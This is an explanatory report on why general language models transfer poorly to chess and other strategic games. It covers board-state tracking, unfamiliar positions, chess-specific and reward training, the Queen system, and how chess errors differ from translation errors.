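ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games, similar to video games, that they can't have studied. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The organisation behind the test keeps some of the games secret to prevent memorisation. In the summer of 2026, ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as easy for people but hard for AI.

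That changed within months. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry notes forward. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a different connection, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter. OpenAI says Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The 37-point gap between the two setups is another sign that a game score can depend heavily on the interface, as o4-mini's did in LLM CHESS.

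Astra's result shows that a general model can now learn the rules and goal of a new game as it plays. It is weaker evidence of strategic strength, because people find these games easy, whereas the difficulty of chess and poker depends on the opponent.

A competition based on the video game StarCraft does involve strong opponents, but the models write programs to play it rather than playing it themselves. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write its program. The models could run practice games and revise their code, and those that practised most against strong opponents tended to do best. GPT-6 Astra came first overall, but its programs won only 7% of their games against three of the best programs written by people. The one-hour limit held the models back, and the test measures programming as much as strategy.

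## Why does transfer stop short in strategic games?

A general model could play chess poorly because it loses track of the board, repeats familiar patterns without calculating, or has had too little of the right training. A mistake may also do more damage in chess than in translation. These explanations can all be partly true, so the most useful experiments remove one difficulty and measure how much of the weakness remains.

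### Losing track of the board

A game record lists only the moves, so to work out where the pieces stand after White's 20th move, a model has to apply 39 moves in order, counting both sides. Researchers call this state tracking. A mistake about one piece can make every later position wrong. The most visible sign of failure is an illegal move, such as a rook passing through a pawn.

Even rare errors add up over a game. If each move is legal with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ legal moves in a row is $p^n$. If 99% of its moves are legal, a model plays 40 moves without an illegal one only 67% of the time ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). At 99.9%, it does so 96% of the time. In practice, illegal moves probably cluster in unusual positions, so more games would be free of them than the formula predicts.

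*ChessBench* (2026) gives each model a coherence score, which is the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal move. The scores below come from a summary of the benchmark that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in July 2026, so they are less reliable than figures from the benchmark's own site. According to the summary, weak play results from losing track of the board. But the three models that appear in both of its top-five lists, one for coherence and one for rating, rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

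| Model | Coherence | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 1149 |

Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but something besides illegal moves must separate these players.

The summary's main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without help and 73% of the time with a list of the legal moves. Choosing from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so the failures in the other 27% of cases must have another cause, such as answers in the wrong format. Some of the failures without the list may have had the same cause.

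Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, tested state tracking directly. They used FEN, the standard one-line code for a position, which describes the start of a game like this:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1
```

In the code for a chess position, letters stand for pieces, with lower case for Black, and each 8 stands for a row of eight empty squares. The rest of the code gives the side to move, the castling rights and some counters. The researchers gave a position and one to five legal moves to six versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and asked for the code of the resulting position. None of the models got any answers right. One wrong digit could make an otherwise correct answer wrong, but a score of zero still suggests that these small models couldn't follow even a short sequence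 of moves.

With enough chess training, a language model can learn to track the board from a list of moves. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained one small network on lists of moves and another of the same size on positions. Both made legal moves almost every time, so the first must have learned to follow the board well enough to obey the rules. But the network trained on moves chose Stockfish's best move only 40% of the time, compared with over 60% for the one trained on positions. Junkin and Nathanson suggest that the need to reconstruct the board makes the task harder. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two networks trained on different collections of games and processed their input differently, and each result comes from a single training run.

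How the tokenizer splits the code also matters. Junkin and Nathanson couldn't get pretrained language models to learn chess with the models' usual tokens, which merged neighbouring pieces into one unit, such as "pk" for a pawn and a king. Training worked once every character had its own token.

Removing illegal moves does not by itself produce good play. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, connected RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion weights, to a program that rejected bad moves and explained why. The model had up to ten attempts at each position in a set of checkmate puzzles. It produced a legal move in 95.3% of positions, up from 19.3%, and found a correct move in 21.2%, up from 1.2%. A player who tried ten different legal moves at random, out of about 30, would find the best one a third of the time, so the checker revealed little hidden skill.

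LLM CHESS also shows that difficulty tracking the board over a long game can't be the whole explanation. The models could ask to see the current board before every move, yet most of those without reasoning still couldn't beat an opponent that moved at random, even when they followed the procedure.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model that always sees the current position may still depend on having seen similar ones in training. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this with 1,500 positions of three kinds. A third were common opening positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from ten random moves by each side, and none were in the database. The last third had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

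They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, giving each the position in FEN and asking for the best move. They measured how much the move worsened the player's position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000:

$$\ell = \min\big(\max(0,\; v_{\text{before}} - v_{\text{after}}),\; 1000\big)$$

Here $v$ is Stockfish's evaluation from the player's point of view. An illegal move also counted as 1,000. The table shows the average loss for the newer models, so lower is better. Gemini and Claude used the least reasoning their settings allowed. Some of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from averages and percentages in the paper.

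| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

Every model did much worse as the positions became less familiar. The rise in illegal moves is the most convincing evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in common openings to 51.6% with pieces on random squares, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Illegal moves account for 720 of the 830 points that Claude lost on average in the random positions. Some of Claude's illegal moves were answers that couldn't be read as chess moves, but these made up only 14.4% of its answers across the whole test, far too few to explain the rise.

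When Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves, the GPT models without substantial reasoning still played no better than chance on random squares. In common openings, however, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70% in common openings but by only 6% on random squares.

Reasoning narrowed the gap between random positions and common openings in absolute terms but widened it in relative terms. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 lost about 16 times as many points per move in random positions as in common openings, and with moderate reasoning about 25 times as many. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. But the difference between the two kinds of position fell from about 795 points per move to 287, a drop of more than half.

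The ratio is a poor guide because mistakes may lose more in random positions. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero had a milder form of the same problem. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 points depending on the kind of position, a factor of 14. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a similar ratio. The study had no human players, so we don't know how much worse a person of similar strength would have played in the random positions.

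Reasoning seems to let recent models calculate moves ahead, at least in positions from ordinary chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) asked models for the best move and the moves likely to follow. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a sequence without a serious mistake in 66.9% of 1,000 tactical puzzles and 63.0% of 1,000 positions from human games. Such sequences would be hard to produce by recognising only the first move. However, the puzzles came from Lichess's public collection, so Gemini may have trained on some of them.

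With about 30 legal moves at each step, there are roughly $30^4$, or 810,000, possible sequences for the next two moves by each side. A model can examine only a small fraction of them, and recognising patterns helps it choose which. Pattern recognition is therefore part of good play, but it becomes a weakness when the patterns are misleading and the model doesn't check them.

Poor chess is also weak evidence that a language model cannot reason in general. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

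### What training on chess achieves

Transformers are suited to chess, since training them on it helps enormously. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 15 billion moves that Stockfish had scored. It reached 2895 Elo in fast games against people on Lichess, although Hwang and colleagues give another rating of 2299 and report that it solved 95.4% of Lichess puzzles. The network plays without searching through possible continuations, so even very strong chess doesn't require step-by-step calculation during the game.

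This also works for a network that started as a language model. Junkin and Nathanson fine-tuned a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights on positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. The training raised the share of positions in which it found the best move from about 0.6% to 58%. Its estimated rating afterwards was 2630, about 500 points higher than that of the smaller network trained on lists of moves. Llama's prompts included the legal moves, which makes its 99.9% rate of legal moves less impressive. But the prompts didn't indicate which move was best, so they can't explain its strength.

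The web already contains records of millions of games, but a typical amateur game teaches a model less directly than a position labelled with the best move. A game record includes the player's mistakes and usually leaves the position implicit. Training on players of mixed strength doesn't strictly limit a model to their level, though. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) cites work in which a transformer played better than anyone in its training games, apparently because the players' individual errors cancelled out.

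Narrow training can also produce high scores without broad skill. Tang trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million weights, on 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles. It found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model over 100 times larger and trained on a broad range of chess text, did so in 27.9%. A version of KinGPT trained only on positions from full games scored 2.2% on the same puzzles. Tang attributes the high score to pattern matching.

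The low score is weak evidence for that view, because the version trained on full games had only about 55,000 training positions. Tang also kept the test positions out of the puzzle training data, so KinGPT must have learned patterns that apply to new puzzles. But it was trained almost exclusively on positions with a winning tactic, and most positions in a game have none.

### Altered positions and other versions of chess

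Mészáros and colleagues tested whether chess training teaches the rules in a general form. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions and Stockfish's preferred moves. Before training, they removed every position with more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three queens, and every position in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on positions of these kinds and on stranger ones.

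| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Games with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Unlike the general models tested by Pleiss and colleagues, the network obeyed the rules most of the time even in positions that could never arise in a normal game, although the two studies used different unusual positions. Training a network to predict the next move can evidently teach it to apply the rules well beyond the positions it was trained on.

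Choosing good moves was harder. Some of the drop in the last column is misleading, because many opening moves are equally good. In shuffled starting positions, the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. In the positions with many knights, that fell to 13.8%, so its strategy had failed almost completely there.

Full games showed the same pattern. In Chess960, a version of chess with shuffled starting positions, 99.4% of the network's moves were legal. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all, 96.0% were legal. At that rate, only about a fifth of games would reach 40 moves without an illegal one. The network finished last in a Horde tournament with five weakened versions of a chess engine adapted to the game, winning 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. It did better as Black even though it had to capture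 every pawn instead of giving checkmate. Capturing pieces is useful in ordinary chess too, which may explain why some of the network's skill carried over.

### Why reward training reached a plateau

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics, so it might be expected to do the same for chess. Hwang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5, in versions with 3 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles and included the legal moves in each prompt. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose a move several times for the same position. Training then made the choices that scored above the group's average more likely:

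$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and a positive $A_i$ strengthens that answer.

One version of the training gave a reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. If every attempt at a position is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that position. Suppose a model picks at random from 30 legal moves and gets eight attempts. The chance that at least one is right is $1 - (29/30)^8$, or about 24%, so the model would learn nothing from about three quarters of the positions. This probably explains why the method failed completely for two of the three models.

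In the other version, the reward for each move was the chance of winning after it, as estimated by the DeepMind transformer. A decent move got a higher reward than a terrible one, even if neither was best. This generally worked better, but accuracy on puzzles levelled off at 25–30%. For comparison, the researchers cite 66.5% for models rated 1800.

The researchers then tried to improve the reasoning itself by fine-tuning two of the models, before the reward training, on 1,000 explanations of chess positions written by OpenAI's o3. The models wrote more thorough analyses afterwards but reached a similar plateau, and Llama did worse than before.

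Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models learned too little about chess from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities they already have. The models' failures at following moves support this, as does a test in which they chose the better of two moves. None scored above 54%, and guessing would give about 50%.

The experiment doesn't prove the explanation by Hwang and colleagues, because the researchers didn't vary how much chess was in the pretraining data. They also used small models and fewer than 20,000 positions, while Junkin and Nathanson trained Llama on a collection of billions. A fairer test would train a model on a lot of chess first and then apply the same rewards. The training of Qwen3-8B for ChessArena followed roughly that order, and the rewards then clearly improved its play. That fits the explanation, though the two studies measured playing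 strength differently.

### Queen: a language model with an engine's network inside

Princeton's Queen gets its chess knowledge from a different source. Bhaskar and colleagues connected SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights, to a network from Leela Chess Zero with 240 million. Leela's network processes the 64 squares of the board and is very strong on its own, but it can't explain its choices. The researchers added connecting layers through which the language model can draw on Leela's internal numbers as it writes. They trained the system in three stages:

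1. **Reading the board.** The system answered questions about the pieces on the board, the legal moves, and the position after up to eight further moves. Only the connecting layers and new tokens for pieces and squares changed.
2. **Learning to explain.** It trained on about 8,400 chess explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. **Learning from its own analysis.** It suggested three moves and analysed the position after each. Another language model combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position. If Stockfish judged the new line of play to be an improvement, the explanation became training material. The researchers repeated this process seven times.

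Queen's rating rose from 1782 before the third stage to 2697 at the end. On the same scale, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, both with high reasoning effort. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on Lichess. The models' ratings are based on only 32 games each and are not comparable with those on ChessBench, where Gemini is rated more than 1,000 points lower.

The rating of 514 without the engine network is best compared with 1782, not 2697, because the researchers removed the network before the third stage. It also seems to be the lowest rating that the test can give. Another model with that rating lost all 32 of its games, and the paper marks the 514 for Queen with the same asterisk.

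The language model evidently needed both a source of chess knowledge and training in how to read it. When the researchers kept Leela's network but skipped the questions about the board, the rating was also 514. Without Leela, the model received the positions as text and answered the same questions, but found an acceptable first move in only 9.7% of the tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the connected system.

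A language model can play well without an engine network, as Junkin and Nathanson's Llama did. Their model learned from far more examples of good moves, whereas the version of Queen without Leela had only a few thousand explanations to learn from. Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's moves. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. Leela still plays better than Queen, so some of Leela's skill doesn't transfer to the language model.

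Queen plays chess better than it explains its moves, so playing well and describing the reasons accurately are apparently separate skills. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and its own 3.61. Sol may favour its own style, but it also scored Gemini higher than Queen.

### An opponent who looks for mistakes

In Kolasani and colleagues' experiments, o4-mini blundered on 4.2% of its moves. If blunders were independent, it would get through 40 moves without one in only 18% of games:

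$$0.958^{40} \approx 0.18$$

The same rate of serious errors can do far more harm in chess than in translation. A translator who seriously mistranslated 4.2% of sentences would make about two such errors in a 40-sentence text. Most readers could still follow it, and an average quality score would fall only a little. In chess, a single blunder can decide the game if the opponent takes advantage of it.

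The damage a blunder does depends on the opponent. Beginners often fail to punish blunders and make plenty of their own. A strong player punishes most of them and can steer the game towards positions that the other side handles badly. The sentences in a translation test don't change in response to the translator.

How well a chess model transfers to Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, seems to depend on its opponent. The transformer trained by Mészáros and colleagues came third of six against weakened versions of Stockfish in standard chess, but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Those ratings come from different pools of players, but the share of players it ranked above also changed little, from 48.5% in standard chess to 42.9% in Chess960. The researchers suggest that people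 also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled pieces hurt both sides. Stockfish calculates in the same way whatever the starting position.

Models from late 2025 also did poorly on single positions, such as those in Epoch AI's puzzles, so having an opponent can't be the only reason for their weak play. The puzzles came from games that began with six random moves by each side, which made memorised openings less useful.

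### How chess differs from translation

| | Translation | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track | The source text stays in the prompt | The position changes with every move |
| Unfamiliar cases | New sentences mostly combine known words and phrases | A small change on the board can reverse the best choice |
| Training text | Translations and ordinary text in both languages help | Most game records show moves without positions or explanations |
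| Effect of an error | Often limited to a phrase or sentence | Can lose the game |

Even when a chess prompt contains the current position, the positions that matter most are often several moves ahead. The model has to work out those positions itself and keep track of where each piece would be. In translation, by contrast, the model can refer back to the source sentence before writing each word, so an earlier mistake doesn't remove the information it needs for the next word.

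Unfamiliar input is also easier to handle in translation than in chess. A model that has never seen a sentence has usually seen most of its words in similar contexts, and those words keep much the same meaning. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can open a line to the king and turn a strong move into a losing one, so two positions can look almost identical as text but require different moves.

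The difference in training material may matter most, because almost everything a model reads in a language can help it translate. Ordinary Xhosa text improved Llama's translations from Xhosa about as much as paired sentences did. A model can learn chess vocabulary from an article about a tournament, but the article rarely contains enough information to work out why one move was better than another. Training on labelled positions produces strong results, which suggests that much of the gap comes from a lack of suitable material.

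Translation can become more like chess when exactness matters. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet can make an otherwise excellent translation dangerous. An average score over many sentences would hide such an error, whereas a lost game makes a serious error in chess obvious.
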